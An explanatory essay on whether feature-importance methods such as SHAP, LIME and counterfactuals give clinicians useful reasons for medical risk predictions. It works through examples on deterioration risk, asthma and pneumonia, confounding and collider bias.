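# Feature-importance explanations and the reasons clinicians ask for

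## What a feature-importance explanation says and what doctors mean by a reason

Medical prediction models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease or will soon come to harm, and many are too complex for anyone to read directly. To make the output easier to use, developers often attach a feature-importance explanation (also called feature attribution). It lists the facts about the patient that went into the model (its "features"), with a score for each that shows how far it moved the prediction up or down. SHAP is the most common family of methods for computing these scores. Researchers and clinicians disagree about whether such a list gives doctors what they need, partly because the people who build these tools and the people who treat patients often use the word "explanation" differently.

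Suppose a 68-year-old man is in a high-dependency unit three days after surgeons removed part of his bowel. The hospital's deterioration model, a program that predicts which patients will soon become critically ill, puts his risk for the next day at 50%. A bar chart beside the number shows +25 points for the vasopressor he is receiving (a drug that raises blood pressure) and +15 for the high level of lactate in his blood. Lactate can build up when tissues run short of oxygen, but also for other reasons. The doctor on duty looks at the chart and asks why.

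### How the scores come about

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model uses only these two features. Its output is 10% for a patient with neither, 20% with high lactate only, 30% with a vasopressor only, and 50% with both. The man has both, so his risk is 40 points above the starting value, and the method has to divide those 40 points between the two features. If it adds the features one at a time, the division depends on which one goes in first.

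| Order | Points added by lactate | Points added by the vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Vasopressor first | 50 − 30 = 20 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

The average over all orders is the Shapley value. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it is a rule for dividing joint winnings among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on it. For any number of features the formula is

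$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the full set of features, S is any group of them that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when it uses only the features in S. The term in square brackets is what feature i adds to that group. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, S is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case gets a weight of one half.

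Lundberg and Lee prefer this rule because, they argue, it is the only one of its kind with three properties. The scores and the starting value add up to the model's output (10 + 15 + 25 = 50). A missing feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score does not fall.

The doctor cannot work out from the chart what the model would output if the lactate came back normal. Lactate alone adds 10 points and the vasopressor alone adds 20, which would bring the man to 40%. The model gives 50% because it adds another 10 points when both are present, and the Shapley value splits those points equally between the two features. A different model that gave 25% for lactate alone, 35% for the vasopressor alone and 50% for both would have no such interaction, but it would produce the same two bars. Subtracting the lactate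 bar from 50% suggests that the output would be 35%, but the model in the example gives 30%.

In the example, "without lactate" means that the result is normal, whereas in SHAP it means that the result is unknown. SHAP starts from the average prediction when nothing is known about the patient. As it adds features, it takes the model's average output over patients, given only the features added so far. Every score is therefore relative to a comparison group. For a simple linear model, Lundberg and Lee derive the score as the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. By that formula, the same lactate result would get a high score against the average of a whole hospital and perhaps a negative one against the average of an intensive care unit.

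Exact computation is also impractical for most models, since 30 features already give more than a billion groups. Practical versions rely on sampling and commonly assume that features vary independently. Lactate and vasopressor treatment do not, because both are associated with failing circulation. The software can then query the model about combinations that few real patients have, and little is known about how the model behaves on them.

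A chart from real data looks much like the invented one. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, fitted a model to 1,189 heart disease records with 11 features and explained its output for a randomly chosen patient. The type of chest pain lowered the predicted probability by 0.15, and the slope of one segment of the exercise heart tracing raised it by 0.14. With the smaller contributions included, the patient's predicted probability was 0.19 below the average. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that these numbers describe associations the model has learned, not causes.

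### Other forms of explanation

SHAP is a post hoc method, meaning it produces an explanation after training for a model that people cannot read directly. Several other post hoc methods also produce feature scores, which do not always agree with SHAP's or with each other.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Copies closer to the real patient count more in the fit, and the linear model's weights are the explanation. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The weights need not add up to the model's output as Shapley values do, and if the model is highly nonlinear even close to this patient,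 no linear model will describe it well there.

Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the real one. At each step it records how sensitive the output is to each feature. The score is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where x is the real input and x′ the reference. These scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, so on the face of it the method does the same job as SHAP. But Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small case where the two part ways. Let the output be the smaller of two numbers, with both at 0 in the reference and at 1 and 3 in the real input. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, which is the one holding the output down at every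 point on the line. The Shapley value gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed Integrated Gradients, concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective. "How much did this feature matter?" has no single correct answer until someone has fixed a rule for sharing credit.

For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. Grad-CAM, a common way to make one in radiology, traces the predicted class back to a late layer of the network and marks the regions that contributed most. The map is coarse and does not show which property of a region, such as its density, edge or texture, made the difference.

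A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the patient's data that would have changed the prediction, and it contains no scores. Suppose the hospital's model raises an alert at 40%. For the man in the high-dependency unit, one counterfactual is "with normal lactate, the output would have been 30% and there would have been no alert", and another is "without a vasopressor, it would have been 20%". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper on automated decisions and European data protection law, describes a way to find them. The software searches for an input that gives the desired output and is as close as possible to the original. To measure closeness, it divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and adds up the results, which tends to produce answers that alter only a few things. A counterfactual also has to describe a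 possible person, so the choice of distance measure matters a good deal. With a cruder measure, a search on law students' records returned a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student.

Rule-based explanations are the oldest form. MYCIN, an early expert system for identifying the bacteria behind severe infections, used rules written by people, so a trace of the rules it had used served as an explanation. One rule was roughly that if the organism is Gram-negative (a result from a laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is Neisseria. For the man with the high lactate, a rule would be "if lactate is high and the patient is on a vasopressor, raise an alert". Such a rule gives conditions that are enough for the output, but doesn't show whether another combination would also have been enough.

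### Four meanings of "why?"

All of these answer some question about the prediction, but a doctor who asks "why?" may be asking a different one. There are at least four possibilities.

**Why did the model give this output?** For this patient, the model started from 10%, then added 15 points for lactate and 25 for the vasopressor. Feature attribution answers the question directly, subject to the choices above about how to share credit. The true answer may have no medical content. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the outcome, and a correct attribution for a model trained on it would list that number near the top. The answer is also not much like a colleague's explanation of a decision. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that giving someone's reasons means showing the decision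 in a favourable light from that person's point of view, which presupposes a person with beliefs and concerns. On Graff's view, a black-box model does not meet that condition, and talk of "the model's reasons" encourages users to rely on it too much.

**What evidence shows that this patient is at risk?** A surgeon who asks for a reason over the telephone at night is asking this question. A good answer would be that the man's lactate has doubled since midnight, his heart rate is climbing, his abdomen has become rigid and he has passed almost no urine. The model may use only some of these facts. An attribution score overlaps with this kind of answer when the model has picked up on medically sensible signs, but it measures how much a sign affects the model's output, while the surgeon wants to know how strong the sign is as evidence. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence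 in medicine* distinguishes the explanations physicians give each other in medical reporting from a teacher's explanation to a student and from scientific explanation in the strict sense, and focuses on the first. The clinicians interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (2019) seem to have had much the same thing in mind, since they described explainability as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues.

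**What is making the patient ill?** The surgeon worries that the join in the bowel has leaked and the infection has spread to the blood. The cause could also be internal bleeding, or the epidural controlling the man's pain, since an epidural can lower blood pressure by itself. Any of these could produce the same two bars.

Evidence and cause are easy to confuse in medicine because a physician infers the diagnosis from the patient's data, and the diagnosis in turn explains the data (Maung, 2016, *The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses*). Breathlessness and swollen legs are evidence of heart failure, and heart failure causes them. Maung also shows that a good predictor can fail as an explanation. Calf pain and a clot in the lung each make the other more likely, but the lung clot does not explain the calf pain, because a clot in the leg causes both. For Maung, a diagnosis explains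 the symptoms when it identifies the actual cause in this patient and the physician understands the mechanism by which that cause produces them. A list of feature-importance scores contains neither the cause nor the mechanism.

**What would change if we treated him?** The doctor may want to know whether more fluid, antibiotics or a second operation would lower the man's risk. That means comparing what would happen to him with and without the treatment. The chart doesn't show this. Its +25 for vasopressors doesn't measure what the drug does to him, because doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients. The counterfactual explanation "with normal lactate, no alert" describes what the model would output for a different record, though its wording can suggest a treatment effect. It does not follow that lowering the man's lactate would make him any safer.

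Doctors can know that a treatment works without knowing why. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) recounts the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons could cure it, but nobody knew how they worked. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed because boiling the juice or storing it in copper tubes destroyed most of its effect. These failures went unexplained until the discovery of vitamin C.

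*Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research hub on causal methods for health care, describes a hypothetical model that flags a patient for sepsis with low blood pressure as the leading feature. The chart shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading, but a reader could easily conclude that sepsis made the pressure drop, which may well be true. Boge and Mosig, who quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's contrast between how a model works and how the world works, think the first can sometimes help explain the second. If a model predicts reliably, the features it depends on may be a clue to a mechanism that nobody has noticed, which researchers can then test. This use of attribution in research requires further experiments, so it offers little to someone who has to decide about a second operation tonight.

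Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, suggest that feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. A counterfactual about the patient would provide that justification, but the counterfactuals that current software produces are mostly about the model.

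### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model can be faithful but implausible, or the reverse. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it matches what a knowledgeable person expects. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, calls faithfulness "fidelity" and gives examples of plausibility: a heat map for pneumonia that highlights the part of the lung where a radiologist would look, or a heart disease model whose top features are blood pressure and cholesterol. Plausibility is fairly easy to measure, for instance by how much a heat map overlaps with a region that an expert has marked.

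Ribeiro and colleagues built a case in which an explanation was faithful to the model but implausible as a reason. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. LIME's explanation for a misclassified husky highlighted the snow. Snow is an absurd way to recognise a wolf, but the explanation correctly showed what the classifier relied on. It was useful only because it was both faithful and implausible, which exposed a fault in the model.

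*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes models for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heat map for such a model would highlight the drain. A heat map that highlighted the collapsed edge of the lung would look much better to a radiologist but would be false. The review treats the second case as more worrying because nobody can tell it from a faithful explanation by looking. A reassuring explanation for one scan also doesn't show that the model relies on the right region in the next. CHAI shows two scans that the same brain tumour classifier labelled correctly. The region it depended on lay over the tumour in one scan and was the patient's eyeball in the other.

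Faithfulness is hard to test. Blotting out the highest-scoring pixels and checking whether the output drops is unreliable because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate a fault in the explanation method from a fault in the model or from the side effects of altering the image, so they instead stated properties that a good method ought to have. The radiology review warns that if two methods disagree about the same scan, believing the one that fits clinical expectation is confirmation bias. A doctor who does so will never discover that the model is relying on the chest drain.

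An explanation can be plausible to doctors and faithful to the model even when the prediction is wrong. Any intensive care doctor would expect lactate and a vasopressor to raise the risk for the man in the high-dependency unit, and the chart may well show accurately how the model got to 50%. But if his vasopressor is adrenaline, the drug can raise lactate even when the tissues have enough oxygen, and his real risk may be much lower.

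## The case for showing clinicians feature importance

The adrenaline example also gives a reason to show the chart. A doctor who sees only the 50% figure has nothing to correct. A doctor who also sees the two bars and knows the drug may notice that it could account for both, and so treat 50% as too high. Supporters of feature importance have cases like this in mind, where the chart shows which features to examine and the doctor uses their own knowledge to interpret them.

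### What ten clinicians asked for

Sana Tonekaboni and three colleagues based an early statement of this view, *What Clinicians Want*, on interviews with ten clinicians at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and five of the ten were residents. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and centred on an imagined system. The intensive care clinicians heard about an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians heard about a score that put a patient in a high-risk category although the patient looked generally well.

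In both scenarios the model disagreed with the clinician, and the interviewees valued importance scores largely as a way to handle that disagreement. If they knew which features had driven the alert, they could compare those features with their own assessment of the patient. In the emergency department, the top features would also show them which facts about a patient to look at first. The interviewees considered the factors behind an alert essential to deciding whether to order more tests, go back to the bedside or intervene. A junior intensive care clinician said that a bare number would carry less weight in a decision than one whose meaning was clear. A junior emergency clinician instead wanted to use the scores to give the developers feedback on what was causing false alarms.

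They also asked for a lot of information that a ranked list does not contain. They wanted to know how certain the model was of each prediction, and suggested that the system report only high-certainty predictions, because constant alarms already wear staff down. Intensive care clinicians wanted to see the change in the patient's state that had led to the prediction. A high lactate means something different when it is falling than when it is rising. One senior clinician wanted the equation and its weights, but added that too much detail would not help. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an explanation should also lead to some action. A high score for age does not help a doctor who would do the same thing for a patient of any age.

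The ten people interviewed were describing what they wanted from a system that did not exist, and most already knew something about clinical machine learning. One prepared question was rather leading, since it asked whether seeing the most influential measurements would be helpful and might save time. The interviews are still good evidence that importance scores address a question some acute-care clinicians have. Larger preference studies are needed to show how widely clinicians share that preference, and Tonekaboni and colleagues left open whether a tool that meets these wishes is any more useful.

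### What the list adds to the number

Suppose the man's vasopressor infusion stopped an hour ago, but the electronic record still shows it as running. The feature-importance chart attributes 25 of the points in the 50% prediction to the infusion, so the doctor can discount the prediction without knowing anything else about the model. With the 50% figure alone, the doctor couldn't see the error and would have to guess which of perhaps dozens of inputs was out of date.

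A list also helps a doctor combine the prediction with facts that are not among the model's inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how hard this is with a black box. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict re-arrest, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. Similarly, the surgeon who has felt the man's rigid abdomen needs to know which findings the prediction already includes to decide how far above 50% to raise the risk. Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly. A full list of features is a partial substitute because it shows which inputs the model had.

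The most persuasive argument for showing clinicians a feature-importance list is that it helps them catch absurd predictions. Nobody needs training in machine learning to reject a forecast based on a patient's identification number. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a review, cites the famous example of a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. The review also describes an "interpretability gap", in which the list names a feature without showing why it counted, so clinicians supply a reason from their own knowledge and tend to assume that the model used the feature for that reason. A list is therefore much better at exposing a ridiculous feature than a sensible feature that the model uses badly. For example, it would show "lactate" even if the model were responding to the fact that someone ordered the test at three in the morning, rather than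 to the result.

### The objection that explanations must be wrong

All of this assumes that the list describes the model correctly, which Rudin denies. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who can't tell which explanations are wrong have no basis for trusting any of them, or the model.

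Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) also argue, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, that explanations can mislead users. The rationale the software supplies need not be the actual basis for the prediction, so users get the false impression that they understand the model better, which the article calls "ersatz understanding". They accept that rough approximations can help researchers generate hypotheses, but they oppose the idea that regulators should require explanations before a medical device reaches the market.

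In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) use an example to show how an approximation can mislead someone who acts on it. They invented admissions data for 150 law-school applicants, each with an entrance test score and a college grade average, and fitted a neural network that separates admissions from rejections along a curved line. They then explain the network by approximating the curve with a straight line. The two lines agree almost perfectly for applicants near the average. But for an applicant with a very high test score of 175, the straight line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires at least 3.4. Babic and Cohen acknowledge that in practice LIME would draw a new line for each applicant, but they think this makes matters worse because the stated reasons then change from person to person.

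Rudin's argument proves less than it seems to. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, but what remains may still be true. In the two-feature example, the Shapley values of 15 and 25 are exactly right, but the chart omits the interaction between lactate and the vasopressor. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, argues that every interpretation is an approximation that loses information, so it is unproductive to keep finding counterexamples to show that another method isn't perfectly faithful. A 10% error rate doesn't make an explanation useless either, since doctors rely on tests that err about as often. They can rely on those tests because they know roughly how often the tests err and have other evidence to weigh against the results, but they usually have neither for a chart of importance scores.

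Rudin has a stronger point about explanations that name the wrong feature. A model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history will give outputs that correlate with race. An explanation model could reproduce those outputs quite accurately with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the original model never used race. SHAP can produce a similar error. When it averages the model's output over real patients, a feature that the model ignores can get a score because it correlates with one that the model uses. If a fast heart rate always accompanied a high lactate, the two would get equal scores even if the model never used heart rate. Versions that treat the features as independent avoid this error but run the model on unrealistic patients. Rudin would rather call such outputs "summaries of predictions", which is a fair name for many of them,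 and such summaries can still be useful.

### The reply from Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) grants that post hoc explanations do not reproduce the model's reasoning, but argues that they can still be worth having. Its argument begins with human experts.

Experts' explanations of their judgements often don't match how they reached them, yet people rely on these explanations all the time. A surgeon who decides to reoperate may cite the lactate and the heart rate in good faith, when the deciding factor was how grey the patient looked. Human explanations can also be biased and can make listeners overconfident. Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

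Their critics accept much of this. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree that the human mind is much like a black box. They note that appeal judges assess the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without investigating what really moved the judge. But they conclude that people should ask for a good justification of a decision and give up on explanations of the machine. They argue that a post hoc explanation is supposed to show why the model produced its output but fails to do so. It also doesn't reliably supply good reasons, because it comes from a technical fitting procedure.

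The human comparison is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfect faithfulness, since nobody demands it of a colleague. It is a weaker answer to the charge of ersatz understanding. The surgeon's reasons are claims about the patient, so another doctor can check them at the bedside regardless of how the surgeon actually reached the decision. "Lactate +15" is a claim about the model, and if it is false, the doctor is left knowing only that the man's lactate is high, which they knew already.

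**Functional understanding** of something means knowing what it does without knowing how it does it. Hatherley and colleagues argue that doctors who can predict how a change in the data would change the output have some causal understanding of the system. Such doctors are better placed to judge how much weight the output deserves and to explain their decision to a patient. As evidence, they cite a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post hoc explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, likewise describes the clinical purpose of explanation as anticipating what a model will do and recognising how it might fail.

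Someone who can predict what a model will do next understands it at least partly, and researchers can measure that understanding. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models, tests this idea. An observer sees the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and has to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. The explanation is faithful if it makes the observer's predictions more accurate.

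A SHAP chart might not do well on that test. Subtracting the man's lactate bar gives 35%, but the model would give 30% for a normal lactate, so with an alert threshold of 33% the doctor would wrongly expect the alert to continue. Babic and colleagues suggest another way to get the same understanding, which is to let users request the model's output for altered data. The doctor could then enter a normal lactate and read off 30%. The list would still help by suggesting which value to alter.

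Functional understanding is also limited to the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful account of a perfectly reliable model would not establish how the phenomenon works. Comparing predictions with outcomes, or the explanation with the model, does not show whether the model's calculation matches how the disease produces the outcome. Hatherley and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

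One argument for showing feature importance is that it helps clinicians make better decisions with the software. The main evidence is an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance* (Senoner and colleagues, 2024), in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software showed heat maps than when it gave only a prediction. Whether doctors decide well is arguably a better question than whether they understand the model. Babic and colleagues themselves want regulators to assess how a device performs in its users' hands, preferably in clinical trials. But a gain in accuracy would not show that understanding had produced it, since a heat map may help just by pointing to part of the lung. A list from a deterioration model may not help in the same way, because it mostly names facts the doctor has already seen.

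Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations can also lead clinicians to rely on software too much. They propose making users wait thirty seconds, or commit to their own judgement, before the recommendation appears. Both measures could work equally well without an explanation, so they support careful use of AI in general more than showing feature importance.

**Help in justifying decisions.** Hatherley and colleagues think a post hoc explanation can help clinicians justify what they did, even though it may be unable to show that an output is correct. They think it helps especially alongside "institutional explanations", which cover who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with the clinicians who use it. Information about the system's reliability and known weaknesses would strengthen the justification. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical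 decision-making* similarly pairs practical, non-exhaustive explanations with thorough validation in real clinical settings. Some writers go further and treat an explanation as part of a doctor's duty of care. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents their arguments alongside the view that accuracy is all a responsible doctor needs.

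This reply also mostly changes the subject, because the institutional information would justify the doctor's reliance on the software equally well without the list. Hatherley and colleagues also admit in a note that a justification which isn't the real reason is a poor guide to action. They imagine a manager who fears for their own role and turns down new equipment, citing a genuine shortage of money. The shortage is a good justification, but finding the money would not change the manager's decision. The list by itself can add a modest benefit. It lets the doctor record that the high risk rested on a current lactate result and on a drug that really was running, and that both were checked before anyone called the surgeon.

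### What the view has to show

A feature-importance list can be incomplete, and sometimes wrong, and still be worth a doctor's time if it improves decisions. To show that it does, its supporters need to compare doctors who see the prediction and the list with doctors who see the same prediction alone, and find that the first group more often does the right thing for the patient. If the list changes no decisions, it only gives busy doctors more to read, even if they like it.

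The comparison also has to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, since an average gain can hide a loss on the wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell correct output from incorrect. With the man on adrenaline, one doctor might look at the two bars, think of the drug and discount the 50%. Another might see two familiar warning signs, feel surer than the number alone would justify, and send him for a scan he does not need.

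## The case for explanations that give causes

Both of those doctors use the chart to decide how far to believe the 50%. A doctor might also use it to decide what to do. Stopping the vasopressor could kill the man, but it would seem to be the quickest way to bring the number down, because the vasopressor has the longest bar. Nobody trained in intensive care would make that mistake, but the chart doesn't show why it is one, and with less familiar drugs and tests a doctor will not always know enough to work it out.

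Some researchers conclude that a list of influential features is the wrong kind of explanation for medicine. Doctors act on patients, so on this view a good reason has to include what would happen if the doctor acted differently, and a reason without that can mislead. The +25 correctly describes the model, which has learned that patients on vasopressors tend to be the sickest, and is wrong only if someone takes it as advice.

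A published model has the same property. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, discuss the PREDICT equations, which estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the records of more than 400,000 primary care patients in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the equations give 11%. If the user changes only the medication entry to "no", they give 8%. The most likely reason is that the equations leave out a history of high blood pressure, which led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raised the patients' risk. The drugs themselves may well be lowering her risk.

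### Asthma and pneumonia

A much-cited example comes from the mid-1990s, when researchers at several institutions tested machine-learning methods for estimating a pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, but the researchers chose logistic regression, a much simpler method. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on a standard measure of ranking, which is the chance that a model places a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.

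*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that produced rules people could read. It had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The data did show this, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds, in the slides for his talk *Transparent ML*, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send them home would have withheld the treatment that made their risk low.

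The researchers found the pattern in models that people could read and inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too, although Padmanabhan and colleagues present it as an error in a black-box model. The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not inspect them for similar patterns, such as a low score for pregnant women, who may also receive aggressive treatment.

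Caruana and colleagues later showed that the worry was reasonable by fitting a readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up values from one graph for each feature and a few graphs for pairs of features, and it ranked patients by risk slightly better than logistic regression did. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not picked up. They suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, had lower risk because they get care earlier or get more of it.

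Supporters of feature importance can fairly cite this case, since a readable reason exposed a dangerous pattern. But the rule did not mention intensive care. Researchers had to work that out themselves, and they looked for an explanation because everyone knows that asthma is bad for the lungs. If the feature had been an obscure blood test, they might have mistaken a negative score for a discovery.

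It's also hard to say what the score should have been. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such models, deletes the effect, so that patients with asthma get an average risk. It calls this fix conservative because their real risk may be higher. The records aren't enough to determine the right score, which would have to come from asthma patients whom hospitals had sent home, and there were few of them.

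The prediction was as flawed as the reason given for it. Van Geloven and colleagues call such a number a risk "under current care", meaning the risk for patients like this one if doctors keep treating them as they did in the past. The asthma patients' low risk was correct in that sense but useless for deciding whether to change their care. In other models, no odd feature reveals the problem. British general practitioners use QRISK3, which predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years, when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored that some people in the data started statins during that time. A person may therefore have a low score partly because similar people went on to take the drug, even though every bar on that person's chart could look sensible.

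### How a feature earns a score without causing anything

Training optimizes a model for accurate predictions, regardless of why a feature is informative. A feature may be informative because it causes the outcome, because it is an effect of the disease, such as a fever caused by an infection, or because it shares a cause with the outcome.

When two things occur together because they share a cause, statisticians call it confounding. In medicine, this happens most commonly when treatment is given because of illness. Severe illness leads to both the treatment and the bad outcome, so the two occur together even if the treatment helps. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* cites a model of *E. coli* infections in intensive care, built from 52,554 patients, in which sedative use was among the most influential predictors, alongside age and sepsis. Sedatives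 have risks of their own, but patients on ventilators usually receive them, and the SHAP scores do not separate the harm the drugs do from the condition of the patients. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of diabetes drugs, notes that its own top features may be markers of severe disease or complicated treatment.

Colliders are less intuitive. A collider is a variable with two causes, and once its value is known, learning about one cause gives evidence about the other. If a lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained, even though sprinklers don't affect rain.

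The effect has nearly shaped public policy. In a British study of more than 17 million adults, current smokers had a lower estimated risk of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers. The paper warned against interpreting its statistical model causally, but policy-makers at first took smoking to be protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. Van Geloven and colleagues explain how the estimate could arise. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it attributed some of the harm of smoking to the disease. Respiratory disease is also a collider. Suppose that smoking and an inherited weakness both cause it, and that the weakness also makes covid-19 more deadly. Non-smokers with respiratory disease are then more likely than smokers with it to have the weakness, so they can have a higher risk of dying from covid-19 even if smoking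 protects no one.

The way people come to be included in the data can have the same effect, even when none of the features is a collider. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a covid-19 app whose users are mostly people who exercise little and people with symptoms. Anyone on the app who exercises a lot is probably there because of symptoms, so exercise will seem to be associated with infection. Hospital records also come from a selected group, since people are admitted for many different problems.

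### The breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* how a collider distorts Shapley values, using an example small enough to work by hand. A patient has a blood glucose test for diabetes but has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, is

carbohydrates at breakfast → measured glucose ← diabetes

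In their invented population, 15% of people have diabetes, and what people eat for breakfast is unrelated to whether they have it. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the person has diabetes, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrate, with a standard deviation of 25.

Suppose a patient ate 100 grams at breakfast and has a reading of 145. The probability of diabetes is 15% before either fact is known, and knowing only the breakfast doesn't change it. Knowing only the reading raises it to 81%, because the average reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. Knowing both brings it back to 15%. After 100 grams, the expected reading is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, and the patient's 145 is halfway between, so it favours neither.

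| Order | Points added by breakfast | Points added by glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast first | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose first | −66 | +66 |
| Average | −33 | +33 |

A chart would therefore show a large breakfast lowering this patient's risk of diabetes by 33 points. Breakfast is what statisticians call a suppressor. It carries no information about diabetes by itself, but it helps a model remove noise from a feature that does. Martin and Haufe treat suppression and collider bias as two aspects of one phenomenon, because breakfast gets its score only through the glucose reading, which is a collider.

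Their correction, the causal context or cc-Shapley value, keeps the usual weights and changes what the weights multiply:

$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{X_j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]\bigr)$$

Y is the outcome, 1 for diabetes and 0 for none, and E is its average. The notation do(S), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone has set the features in S to their values instead of just observing them. The feature under study is still only observed.

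If someone set the patient's glucose to 145 with a drip, the reading would give no information about breakfast or diabetes. Learning about the breakfast would also change nothing, so breakfast scores zero in both orders. To score glucose, the calculation sets breakfast instead. Nothing in the graph causes breakfast, so setting it is the same as observing it, and glucose keeps its two earlier contributions.

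| | Ordinary Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | +33 | +33 |
| Breakfast | −33 | 0 |
| Starting value plus scores | 15% | 48% |
| Probability given both facts | 15% | 15% |

The corrected chart no longer contains the absurd claim about breakfast. It also no longer adds up to the prediction, which Martin and Haufe accept as a consequence of treating the feature under study differently from the rest. This is a serious drawback for this patient, because a doctor who saw +33 for glucose and nothing for breakfast would take the test as a sign of diabetes, even though the breakfast has made the reading uninformative. The ordinary chart is wrong about what breakfast does to people, but it summarizes the evidence quite well. A large breakfast is an excellent reason to doubt a high reading, which is why doctors ask about it.

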